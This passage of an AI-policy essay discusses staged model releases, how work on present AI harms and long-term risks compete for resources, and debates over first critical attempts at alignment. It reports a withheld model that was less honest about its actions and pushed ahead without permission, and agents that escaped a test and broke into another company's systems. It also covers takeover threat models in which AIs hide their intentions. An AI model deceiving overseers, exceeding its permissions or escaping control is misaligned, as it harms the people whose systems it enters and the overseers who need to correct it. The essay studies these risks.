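GPT-2's staged release also influenced later proposals. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) discusses it and recommends that outsiders audit models during staged releases. It proposes that a neutral "staged release board" choose who gets early access, so that auditors can report unflattering findings without fear of losing that access. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) lists staged release among the standard options, with GPT-2 as its example.

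It is harder to credit GPT-2 with the practice of offering a model only through a service its developer runs, as OpenAI did with GPT-3 in 2020. Hosting corrects the main weakness of the 2019 procedure, because the company can watch for misuse, change the safeguards and cut people off. But OpenAI also wanted the income, and GPT-3 was too large for most people to run themselves, so the company might well have hosted it even if it had never staged a release. Hosting also works only while the weights stay secret. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before a planned release of the weights, and somebody leaked them 12 days later.

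Safety frameworks, which tie a company's precautions to the results of its tests, also have more than one source. OpenAI had no such framework in February 2019. Anthropic loosely based the levels in its framework on the biosafety levels used in laboratories. In 2019, OpenAI had cited biotechnology and cybersecurity as fields with long experience of deciding what to publish. So where a later practice resembles the GPT-2 release, both may have come from these older fields.

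### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not make its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available, citing the large increase in its capabilities. Instead, it offered the model to selected organisations, including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, so that they could find and repair weaknesses in their software before attackers had a similar model. The programme, called Project Glasswing, included up to $100 million of free use.

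Anthropic had much better evidence than OpenAI had in 2019. In one test, its previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*, looked up a flaw Anthropic had described in the OpenBSD operating system and found a recent fix to 27-year-old code. He thought that calling a model too dangerous to release was "a great way to build buzz", but concluded that the restriction was necessary.

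Both companies limited access at first to give defenders time. But security researchers have long reported flaws privately to software makers and waited for a fix before publishing. Project Glasswing is closer to that practice than to the 2019 GPT-2 release, and a company could have arrived at it without the GPT-2 example.

A less noticed part of Anthropic's plan was a true rehearsal. The company said it would launch its new safeguards with an upcoming Opus model, which posed less risk, and improve them there before offering any model like Mythos to the public. The easier task closely matched the harder one because the same kind of filter had to block the same kinds of request.

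On 9 June, two months after Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It was a model of the same class, with safeguards against hacking and sensitive biological requests. Vetted users got Claude Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes how quickly Anthropic went from thinking no existing safeguards were sufficient to selling a public version. OpenAI had taken nine months to release GPT-2 in full, though that model could barely write a coherent story. Anthropic's shorter delay may mean that the safeguards improved fast, that the first alarm was too strong or that competitors were close behind, but we can't tell which from the dates alone.

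### A model that OpenAI did not release

OpenAI staged a release again that summer. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August the company said it "cannot rule out" that its next model, Astra, had reached the "critical" level for cyberattacks in its safety framework, and slowed the release to test further. OpenAI acted when it could not show that the danger was absent, which was the reverse of what Brundage had feared. In September it released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations, with paying customers to follow within days. Only a small group of trusted testers got the model's strongest hacking abilities, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

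On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. In the *Wall Street Journal* report *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, Zeff (2026) calls this a rare case of a major developer dropping a release over safety. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the paper that the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about which actions it had taken, and more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes trying to use outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

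Staging the release would not have solved this problem. The 2019 procedure controlled how many outsiders got a model and when, on the assumption that the danger began with their access. An agent that deceives people and exceeds its instructions endangers its own developer first. A release schedule could not have stopped the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during a test.

OpenAI has since moved some of its precautions earlier in development. It learnt to do this much more from the failure of July 2026 than from GPT-2. After the break-in, it paused some training for two weeks while it strengthened isolation and monitoring. It also held back certain larger training runs until it had stricter rules for them, and restarted one on 28 August. According to OpenAI's account of the safeguards for GPT-6 Astra, a model must now also pass a test of its alignment, meaning how well it does what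 people want, before staff can use it. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, quotes Jain as saying the company wanted development to be safe "no matter whether that’s in the company, or when we ship it".

### The price of a false alarm

People still bring up GPT-2 when a company warns about a new model. On the day Anthropic released Fable 5, AbuAssar's *GPT-2* (2026), a thread on the programmers' forum Hacker News, opened with an old article about the 2019 decision. One participant thought caution had been more reasonable in 2019, when nobody knew what effects fluent machine-written text would have, and called the warning about Mythos a marketing gimmick. Another asked what a company could publish that people would accept as genuine, and a third began a reply with "almost impossible".

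A reputation for false alarms can make a company's warnings less credible, as another example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that one new model in ten is dangerous, and that a company warns about 90 per cent of the dangerous ones. If it also warns about 10 per cent of the safe ones, a model it warns about has a 50 per cent chance of being dangerous. If it instead warns about half of the safe ones, that chance falls to 17 per cent, and a government might reasonably ignore the warning.

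One early warning should not change a sensible listener's mind that much, and there is little sign that GPT-2 had that effect on the people whose help Anthropic needed. Large technology companies joined Project Glasswing at once. Maintainers of widely used software, including a leading developer of Linux, were already saying that AI-written reports of security flaws had gone from rubbish to mostly real, so the evidence did not come only from Anthropic. The research group Epoch AI later reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, but was unsure how much the model helped in practice with finding them. Comments on a forum are weak evidence of what voters or legislators think, and many of the people who distrusted Anthropic would probably have done so without GPT-2.

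A rehearsal should use a weak model that can do little harm, so if it goes well, nothing happens and the precautions look foolish. Firefighters avoid this problem by telling everyone when they are holding a drill. OpenAI did call its decision an experiment, but it also warned of malicious uses in the same announcement, and the article that opened the Hacker News thread was titled "Too Dangerous To Release".

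## Whether work on present harms leads to neglect of long-term risks

OpenAI lost little besides some credibility when it rehearsed with GPT-2, but practising on a nearer problem usually takes more resources. An official who spends five years regulating chatbots can't spend those years on loss of control, and neither can the campaigners who got the chatbot law passed. Critics of the practice argument therefore worry about crowding out, where one problem takes attention, money or effort away from another. In the worst case, a strategy meant to prepare governments for long-term AI risks would leave fewer people working on those risks than before.

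### Where the people and money go

Few people can both understand a model evaluation and draft a law. If an organisation has ten such people working on long-term risks and moves four of them to a campaign on chatbots, its direct work on those risks immediately shrinks by 40 per cent, while any gain from practice comes later.

The number of people working on AI risk isn't fixed. A campaign about children or jobs can attract staff and donors who wouldn't have joined one about extinction, and some of them may later take an interest in frontier models. Tokson, Arbel and Lin (2024), in *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, argue that concern about either present or long-term AI risks mostly strengthens the case for acting on the other. They point out that legislators can amend a law on present harms instead of starting again, and that red teaming, in which testers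 try to make a model misbehave, can reveal both toxic answers and dangerous knowledge. They also expect a political culture that accepts one AI risk to be more open to the next. These arguments are plausible, but the paper offers no measurements to support them.

The existing funding figures concern the opposite worry, that talk of extinction would take money from work on present harms. It did not obviously do so in 2023, when extinction was in the news. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the group another $1.33 million over three years. That November, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harms.

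Funding for one cause can evidently grow while another gets more media attention, at least when interest in the whole field is rising. Hearing time and technical staff are harder to increase. A legislative committee has a limited number of hearing days each year, and a small agency may have only one team able to test models. Work on present harms is therefore more likely to crowd out work on long-term risks in legislatures and agencies than among charities.

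### What an organisation can count

Organisations can also drift from long-term risks to present harms without anyone deciding to change course. A group that campaigns on chatbots can count the bills it helped pass and the signatures it collected, while a group trying to prevent loss of control may have no visible results even after a year of excellent work. Because funders renew the grants that produced results and managers promote the people who produced them, an organisation that does both kinds of work can end up working mainly on chatbots within a few years.

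Economists have a standard account of why work on one task can lead to neglect of another. In 1991 Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed jobs that combine a task the employer can measure with one it can't. Strong rewards for the measurable task pull effort away from the other. For example, teachers paid by test results may neglect whatever isn't tested. An employer can respond by weakening the rewards or giving the two tasks to different people.

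Direct work on long-term risks can drift in the same way, for example towards raising scores on whichever safety test is easiest to run. Nearer problems are good for practice because they provide feedback, but the usual counts measure how much harm an organisation has relieved and rarely what it has learnt. An agency could settle a thousand complaints about chatbots without getting any better at examining a frontier model.

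### Governments that think they have dealt with AI

A government that has passed several AI laws may feel that it has done its part. Governor Newsom came very close to what critics fear when he cited laws on nearer problems to defend his 2024 veto of SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic AI risks. A year later, however, he signed SB 53, which requires large AI developers to publish how they manage such risks.

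Governments sometimes address present harms and long-term risks together. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses, and also made developers of the most powerful models report their safety tests.

Psychologists study a related question, behavioural spillover, which is how taking one step towards a goal affects people's willingness to take another. *Facilitating Positive Spillover Effects* describes moral licensing, in which people who have done one good thing feel less need to do the next. A first step that was too easy may also do little to encourage a second, because people don't see it as a sign of their own commitment. But a first step sometimes does encourage a second. The literature review in *Behavioral spillover between the use of reusable shopping bags and recycling*, a field experiment, cites critics who find that spillovers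 are often weak, inconsistent and dependent on context. This weakens the case both for fearing that a chatbot law will make legislators complacent and for hoping that it will encourage them to do more.

*Nudging out support for a carbon tax* (2019), by David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein, reports six experiments, one of them with people involved in policymaking. Support for a carbon tax fell when participants could also choose to enrol households in green electricity by default, a cheap measure that would have achieved much less than the tax. The effect disappeared when the researchers made clear how little the default would do and made the tax seem less costly.

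If AI policy works similarly, people who promote a chatbot law as practice should say openly that it does almost nothing about loss of control, though campaigners rarely like to point out the limits of their own bill.

### Suspicious convergence

In 2016 Gregory Lewis, a doctor involved in effective altruism, gave another reason for doubt. He imagined a man called Oliver, who argues that donating to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When a friend says she cares more about human welfare, Oliver says the opera is best for that too. Lewis called such coincidences suspicious convergence, because the best option for one aim is rarely also the best for another, though it is often fairly good.

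People may favour practising on nearer problems partly out of self-interest. Suppose people who have spent their careers on algorithmic bias become convinced that AI could cause human extinction, and then conclude that the best way to prepare is to do more work on bias. They may be right, but they would have liked that conclusion anyway because it lets them keep their jobs, contacts and expertise.

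A simple model illustrates how much reduction in long-term risk a funder might give up by choosing projects for their effect on present harm. In it, the funder has many possible projects, each with one score for reducing present harm and another for reducing long-term risk. Both sets of scores follow a bell curve, and the correlation between them is 0.5. On average, the project that is best for present harm will then beat a typical project on long-term risk by half as much as the project that is best for long-term risk does.

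But the funder has to guess the long-term scores. If the guesses correlate at only 0.3 with the true scores, picking the project with the highest guess delivers 30 per cent of the possible improvement, and the project chosen for present harm does better. So a convenient project could be the right choice if long-term effects are hard enough to predict. Nobody has measured either correlation. Lewis complained that people who make this argument tend to show only that direct work looks speculative, and not that the indirect benefits of their own project are less speculative.

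He did not think that bias proves a claim wrong, and he saw little to suspect in the modest claim that a project is good for two purposes. He also suggested checking whether the practice argument changed the plan, because a new reason for doing something should usually change how people do it. Someone who regulates chatbots mainly for practice should care more about access to company records and the training of investigators than about the exact age limit. If the plan did not change after its supporters discovered the practice argument, the argument probably had little to do with why they chose it.

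### What headlines do to people's worries

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran the best-known experiments on AI and attention, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They tested the reverse of the neglect objection, asking whether warnings about extinction make people worry less about present problems such as bias, misinformation and job losses.

Three online experiments in 2024 involved 10,800 participants in the United States and the United Kingdom. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, that presented AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone the same across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these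 were within ten years, or how great their impact would be.

The table shows the effect of the existential headlines, in points on each scale. Asterisks mark results that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they ran.

| What participants rated | Study 1 (3,000 people) | Study 2 (3,000) | Study 3 (4,800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
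| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |

The correction for multiple testing matters because the researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if all of them had been false, three or four would probably have looked significant by chance. The only sign of distraction, the fall of 0.42 points in the second study, narrowly missed significance after the correction and did not recur in the larger third study. Whatever they had read, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them.

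Hoes and Gilardi's study is decent evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people forget about present harms, but it can't show whether years of work on present harms make people forget about catastrophic ones. The study included a group that read only about immediate harms, and the data are public, so somebody could check whether that group became less concerned about catastrophic risks. But the result would still describe how paid survey participants react to five headlines. As *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, the finding leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and the attention of regulators, which are what the neglect objection is mainly about.

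### Which warnings move people

Some campaigners think present harms could bring more attention to long-term risks by involving people who would otherwise ignore AI. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) make this case in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They cite polls in which about 60 per cent of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI, but few rank AI among the most important problems. They argue that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to care about dangers unlike anything in their own lives.

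In October 2025, a study tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each participant saw four randomly chosen messages at a time and picked the one most likely to make them act and the one least likely, repeating this fifteen times. Messages about jobs did best on average. Messages about children came second and had the most consistent scores. Messages about existential risk came last overall, and only fourth even among people aged 18 to 24.

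The researchers work for organisations that run or advise campaigns. They measured what people said would move them, which can differ from what people do. In their focus groups, for example, people cared a lot about their jobs but rarely thought of politics as the remedy, because many saw retraining as their own responsibility.

A technology founder's LessWrong essay, *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, describes a British trial from March 2026 in which the organisation Social Change Lab randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different AI harms. Environmental harm scored 100 on the trial's index of willingness to act, job losses 58 and extinction 14. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition calling for AI regulation. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action.

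The essay compares this with events outside the laboratory. About 300 people attended a protest by PauseAI, a group that campaigns on extinction risk, which was then its largest. In a small Pennsylvania town, a petition against a proposed data centre got more than 1,800 signatures, and the project was cancelled.

The people who signed that petition got what they wanted, which had nothing to do with loss of control. A company can satisfy many opponents of data centres by paying for its own electricity or building somewhere else. The founder admits that the overlap between such campaigns and the rules needed for frontier AI is the least proven part of the argument. The essay also mentions that a three-person team at the campaign group ControlAI persuaded more than a hundred British parliamentarians to back AI safety measures by talking to them directly about catastrophic risk. This message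 may still persuade the few hundred people who vote on laws even if it fails to persuade the public.

### Whether parents' support carries over

Child safety is the best place to look for support that carries over from present harms to long-term risks, because it has large and determined campaigns. In New York, that support did extend to catastrophic risk. Accountable Tech (2025), a campaign group, and youth activists from across the country backed the RAISE Act, which dealt with dangers such as biological weapons and automated crime and would have done little to stop a chatbot from harming a teenager. According to The Tech Oversight Project (2025), more than 150 parents, some of whom had lost children to harms they blamed on chatbots or social media, urged Governor Hochul in December 2025 to sign the bill as the legislature had passed it. Despite their appeal, Hochul insisted on a weaker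 version.

Child safety is not always the easier cause, as California showed in autumn 2025. Common Sense Media's *Families Devastated by Tragedy Urge Governor Newsom to Sign Kids’ Online Safety* reports that 153 bereaved parents asked Newsom to sign two bills. AB 56 required warning labels on social media, and AB 1064 would have restricted companion chatbots for children. Newsom signed AB 56 and a milder chatbot law. He vetoed AB 1064, a strict bill about a harm that had already happened, two weeks after signing SB 53, a mild bill about catastrophes that had not. A bill's cost to companies may affect its chances more than how near the harm is.

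Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety. Ambrose, who works at a technology policy think tank, complains that many copy age checks, content restrictions and outright bans that did not work in social media policy. If that is right, legislators are getting very little practice at anything new. Companies may be getting more, since McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that technology firms are trying to shape these rules to exempt some of their key products.

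A Republican and a Democrat in Congress introduced the SAFE KIDS Act in June 2026 to make chatbot providers prioritise children's safety, privacy and parental control, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). People who want rules for frontier models would value the same bipartisan support. But an agency could pursue all of the bill's aims without ever testing a model for loss of control.

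The clearest sign of carry-over came in September 2026, when twenty organisations wrote to the leaders of the US Senate. Common Sense Media and the Institute for Family Studies, which are known for protecting children and families, signed alongside the Future of Life Institute and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety. Their request was mainly about catastrophic risk. They asked for binding government safety standards and compulsory independent tests of advanced models, and mentioned further rules on children's chatbots only among other measures that deserved attention.

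It is hard to say how much the chatbot campaigns contributed to the letter. The letter followed a summer of incidents in which AI agents escaped their developers' control, and the signatories cited these as a reason to act. Signing a letter also takes much less effort than lobbying for a bill. The coalition will face a harder test if Congress offers strong rules for chatbots in exchange for weak ones for frontier models.

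### The complaint from the other side

Many people who work on present harms think that attention to long-term risks leads to neglect of present harms. In a paper for AlgorithmWatch, Loi and colleagues argue that speculative risks already receive outsized attention and money. They cite $336 million that Open Philanthropy had given to AI safety research. They also describe how a fellowship programme run by the same funder placed a staff member with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI.

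Loi and colleagues mainly object to multiplying the probability of extinction by the number of future people. Even if the probability is small, the number of people is so large that no injustice to anyone alive today can outweigh the result. They think such calculations look rigorous but rest on guesses and leave no room for rights. A person wrongly refused a job because of software is owed a remedy, whether or not the case teaches regulators anything about superintelligence. Loi and colleagues add that violations of rights could weaken democracies until they can't cooperate in a crisis. This effect is as hard to measure as the similar causal links that Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen proposed.

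They also suspect that companies like to discuss extinction because doing so doesn't threaten their present business. That suspicion is less plausible now than it was in 2025, because OpenAI has since paused some of its training and dropped a planned model over safety.

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, goes further and calls the existential-risk thesis an ideological distraction from the concentration of economic and computing power. He relies heavily on the claim that nobody had seen AI systems behave autonomously in the ways the thesis requires. Eight months later, OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into another company's systems. The agents were not superintelligent, but the incident makes his claim harder to maintain. It does not address his concern about the concentration of computing power.

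*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into steps, each of which needs evidence. For example, talk of existential risk may not have caused the boom in AI investment, since ChatGPT could have caused both. The neglect objection should be tested in the same way. If spending on long-term risks fell after a chatbot campaign, someone would still have to show that the campaign caused the drop.

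In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) answers people who want less talk of speculative risks by arguing that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Emergency doctors accept many false alarms about heart attacks because missing a real one does far more harm. Price criticised the journal *Nature* for an editorial that told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", and thought its editors could not have been certain enough to dismiss a risk of that size.

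Price's rule is a good reason to investigate a risk, but it doesn't determine how to divide a budget. Under the rule, even a tiny chance of a large enough disaster would seem to justify spending the whole budget on preventing it. Price acknowledges this problem but replies that experts' estimates of the risk from AI are far from tiny. A government that accepted the rule could still owe a remedy to the rejected job applicant.

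This is a problem for people who value work on present harms mainly as practice, because a regulator that shares their view has a reason to abandon injured people once it has learnt what it wanted. AlgorithmWatch's position would give the regulator a reason to finish the work.

### Guarding against drift

An organisation that practises on present harms can make drift away from long-term risks less likely by writing down beforehand what it expects to learn, in terms specific enough that it could fail. For example, a regulator looking into a chatbot could set out to discover whether its staff can get the company's records within a week and reconstruct why the model acted as it did, whereas "experience of regulating AI" would be too vague a goal. Investigators would need the same skills if an AI agent escaped. The regulator should also name the people who will use the answer, since lessons tend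 to go unused when nobody is responsible for applying them.

The project then needs a review date. A yearly review makes more sense than a five-year one if AI systems may begin improving themselves within one or two years. People outside the project should carry it out, because those working on it have jobs and reputations that depend on the result. Specialists in frontier AI should return to direct work on long-term risks by default, unless the reviewers find that the project is still teaching them something useful. That decision should be separate from whether to keep the protections the project produced, since a chatbot law may be worth keeping long after people have stopped learning from it.

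The organisation should also reserve some of its staff and money for direct work on long-term risks, and make them hard to divert. British officials were moved from pandemic planning to preparing for a no-deal Brexit, which shows how an urgent task can take staff away from preparing for a later one. Holmström and Milgrom's analysis suggests giving the direct work to separate staff, whose managers don't judge them by how many complaints they close.

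The right size for the reserve depends on how quickly extra spending stops helping. Suppose that results grow with the square root of spending, so that four times the money achieves twice as much. If the whole budget would achieve a when spent on direct work and b when spent on practice, the best share for direct work is a² ÷ (a² + b²). Direct work should therefore still get a fifth of the budget if practice would achieve twice as much, and a tenth if practice would achieve three times as much. Under this assumption, the right share is zero only if direct work would achieve nothing.

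## Whether a decisive first test can be practised for

The square-root rule gives practice no share of the budget if it would achieve nothing. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that practice might achieve very little against the worst outcome. People learn by trial and error when they survive their errors, but the first failure of a sufficiently powerful AI might kill everyone who could have learnt from it.

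### Before and After

In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares divide the development of AI at the point where an AI, or a group of AIs, could kill everyone if it preferred to. They call the periods on either side Before and After. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If development continues, AI will reach that point.
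2. Developers must align an AI Before, because After it could kill them or resist correction.
3. They can safely test their methods only Before.
4. Conditions After differ in kind, because the AI then has a real chance to take over and knows it.
5. If the methods fail After, nobody survives to try again.

They conclude that researchers should not push AI as far as it will go, and that governments should not let them.

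Most of the dispute is about the fourth step. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine that you are considering making your colleague Bob dictator of your country, and first try him out as mock dictator of a town. Bob may behave well while the townspeople are watching and can still beat him up, but that is poor evidence of how he would treat parliament once he commanded the army.

Researchers could try to trick a weaker AI into believing that it can take over, and see what it does. But an AI that falls for the trick is less capable than one that could actually take over, and it has only been told about a weapon, whereas the later AI might build one and understand it in detail. Researchers could also try to read an AI's internal states and recreate the ones it would enter if it could really betray them. This would require a theory of how its mind changes as it becomes more intelligent or builds smarter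 successors, and they could not fully test that theory before relying on it.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that engineers sometimes succeed the first time, as some designers of space probes have, but they think this requires reliable tools and strong theories, and that AI researchers have neither. Even an excellent theory can fail in new conditions. In one of their examples, aliens offer humanity great wealth for making an interstellar delivery, but will destroy humanity if the delivery fails. Scientists who knew only Newton's physics would fail, because it breaks down near the speed of light. Before the attempt, they would have a huge record of correct predictions and a tiny unexplained discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. To save everyone, a regulator would have to refuse permission because of that discrepancy.

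Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a realistic regulator could tell that it should say no. This is partly why they want the world to back away from superintelligence instead of relying on an international coalition to supervise it. If they are right, years of regulating chatbots might even be bad preparation, because a regulator of ordinary products learns to tolerate small unexplained faults.

### What people could learn beforehand

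In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano complained that Yudkowsky often switches between saying that the first critical attempt must succeed and saying that people can learn nothing useful before it. Christiano accepts the first claim but rejects the second.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith draws the same distinction in *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024). He points out that a sip from a new bottle of water is also a critical attempt, because you would learn nothing from being poisoned, but poison is so unlikely that nobody worries about it. The need to succeed first time is frightening only when failure is reasonably likely. People landed on the Moon at the first attempt, after they had learnt enough from similar work with lower stakes.

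Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, expects AI developers to be able to do the same. In *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), he predicts a long series of models, each somewhat more capable than the last and given somewhat more responsibility. An AI might do an intern's work, then manage a team, and eventually govern a town. A catastrophe could come without warning only if all these models hid their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. Barak finds this very unlikely and expects visible failures that get steadily worse. The break-in at Hugging Face appears to be one such failure.

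A reply to Barak explains how visible failures could mislead researchers. AIs above some level of capability, X, might reliably hide their intentions but be unable to take over until they reach a much higher level, Y. Researchers would then catch only the AIs below X, and would have to hope that whatever works on these also works all the way up to Y. The AIs they catch may also be unrepresentative, since an AI that is bad at hiding its intentions probably differs in other ways from one that is good at it. The person who replied still thought that researchers would probably be able to study such AIs in advance, but worried that they would have to do it in a great hurry.

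Another participant wanted developers to show they could solve the easier problems before building more capable models. Current models should almost never lie in their reasoning, delete a user's code or answer when they should refuse. Meeting this standard would not prove that the same methods work After, but a developer that can't stop today's models from deleting code has little basis for claiming to be ready for harder problems.

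Carlsmith also thinks people might avoid some critical attempts altogether. In his view, governments and developers should aim to keep everybody else powerful enough to stop any single AI from taking over. A takeover by several AIs acting together would be harder to rule out, because the defenders might themselves depend on AI. Many AIs could also seize power separately, without any plan. If two of them escape six months apart, people may contain the first before the second gets going, but they probably won't if the escapes come a few days apart. An agency can practise responding quickly to an escape, which could help keep a series of smaller failures from adding up to a fatal one.

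### Gradual progress can still be too fast

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), the post that Miles Brundage criticised, presents practice as the answer to a different problem, a sudden leap to AGI. The company used to expect such a leap. In that case, "practicing for the AGI moment is the only thing we can do", and developers should treat weak systems with more caution than they seem to need. OpenAI now thinks AGI will be one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. If progress is continuous in this way, developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one.

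So OpenAI thinks we can learn from weaker systems whether progress is sudden or gradual. They can stand in for stronger systems in a drill if progress is sudden, and we gain ordinary experience from them if it is gradual. But OpenAI warns that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* (2025) objects that OpenAI never explains what it means by continuous progress. Forecasters usually call progress continuous when it follows the past trend, which can be very steep. If OpenAI meant slow and gradual progress, it would contradict its own forecast that AGI will, beginning within a few years, change the world more than it has changed since the 1500s. People might see such an upheaval coming and still be unable to manage it.

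The same MIRI writer thinks OpenAI has reversed the burden of proof. OpenAI hopes that more capable AI will help align superintelligence, but concedes that this is "not yet proven". The writer argues that a company that thinks its product could cause human extinction should have to show that it will not, and should not build the product to find out.

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument doesn't depend on a sudden jump either. *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a defence of their book, points out that the AIs in the book's catastrophe story can't improve themselves much until after people have lost power. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* (2025), argues that a new model can make old precautions useless even when progress looks steady from a distance. He supports iterative deployment, but only if developers use it partly to work out when to stop.

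Whether practice helps depends on how quickly institutions learn, as well as on whether AI's abilities will jump, which people often argue about. A jump would make lessons from one system less relevant to the next. If institutions learn slowly, they will have few lessons to apply, even if AI improves smoothly.

Suppose a regulator needs three years to write a rule, gather evidence about it and revise it. If dangerous AI is ten years away, the regulator can complete this cycle three times. If it is two years away, the regulator will have a rule and some evidence, but no chance to correct its mistakes.

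According to Barak, measurements by the research group METR show that the length of the tasks AI can do roughly quadruples every year. The table shows how much AI would change during one cycle if that trend continued at a constant rate.

| Length of one cycle | Complete cycles in ten years | Complete cycles in two years | Growth in task length during one cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 3 | 0 | 64-fold |
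| 1 year | 10 | 2 | 4-fold |
| 3 months | 40 | 8 | 1.4-fold |

An AI that can do tasks 64 times as long is not necessarily 64 times as dangerous, but the slowest of these regulators would see a smooth trend as a series of enormous jumps.

The regulator also doesn't know which timeline it is on. If it gives a 30 per cent chance to two years and a 70 per cent chance to ten, it has a 30 per cent chance of getting no cycles, even though the average of 2.1 sounds adequate.

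California has been somewhat quicker than this hypothetical regulator. The break-in that exposed the gap in SB 53's reporting rule came 22 months after the veto of SB 1047, and legislators still had to fix the gap. OpenAI moved much faster, tightening its rules and restarting a delayed training run by the end of August. Companies can evidently complete several cycles while a legislature completes one. This supports OpenAI's faith in learning as it goes, but governments then depend on companies to report what they have learnt.

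Even a short delay late in AI development could help. In the discussion of *The Problem*, MIRI's summary of its case, one participant estimated that a takeover would be about a third as likely if people had three years to work on near-human AI before it clearly became superintelligent. This is one person's guess, but three years would at least give the slow regulator time for one cycle.

### If AI is a normal technology

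Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor do not expect a decisive test. In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they call AI a normal technology, one that may transform society as electricity did but that people can keep control of. New methods become useful products slowly, and organisations take even longer to change how they work. Electricity made little difference to productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, partly because factory owners had to redesign their buildings around it. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

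If AI spreads this slowly, society gets practice without anyone planning it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to test an AI on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones, and think that an AI that dangerously misread its orders would fail while its tasks were still minor. For example, a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might try to steal them, and its owners would then shut it down and redesign it. They consider AI that deceives its testers an important engineering problem, which developers can work on with the help of other AI.

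They class catastrophic misalignment as a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show that the true risk is zero. Their example is the asteroid YR4. In early 2025, astronomers gave it about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and better measurements later settled the question. The comparison is weak because astronomers could measure the asteroid's path without bringing it any closer. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, we might not find out whether the risk from AI is real until the catastrophe happens.

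In a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues that the least cautious users set the pace of adoption. Hospitals may take years to approve a diagnostic tool, but the group cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors already used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without involving their institutions. It expects the most important users to be governments, armed forces and, above all, AI companies, which can immediately use a new model in their own research. It expects a loop of self-improvement to begin within 2 to 10 years. The group predicts that progress will be continuous but dangerously steep, and compares it to the slope of Mount Everest.

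The Hugging Face break-in gives some support to each side. Narayanan and Kapoor thought that the risks of AI come much more from its use than from its development, but OpenAI's agents did their damage during a test. However, the damage was limited and people had time to respond, as one would expect with a normal technology.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend a policy of resilience, which means preparing society to absorb shocks and keep working. They prefer this to restricting who may build powerful AI, because they think restrictions would concentrate power and leave everyone exposed if a single defence failed. Many of their proposals, including technical expertise in government, early warning systems, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, would help whether AI turns out to be a normal technology or a superintelligence. They are more cautious about open models and competing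 regulators, which would help with a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control.

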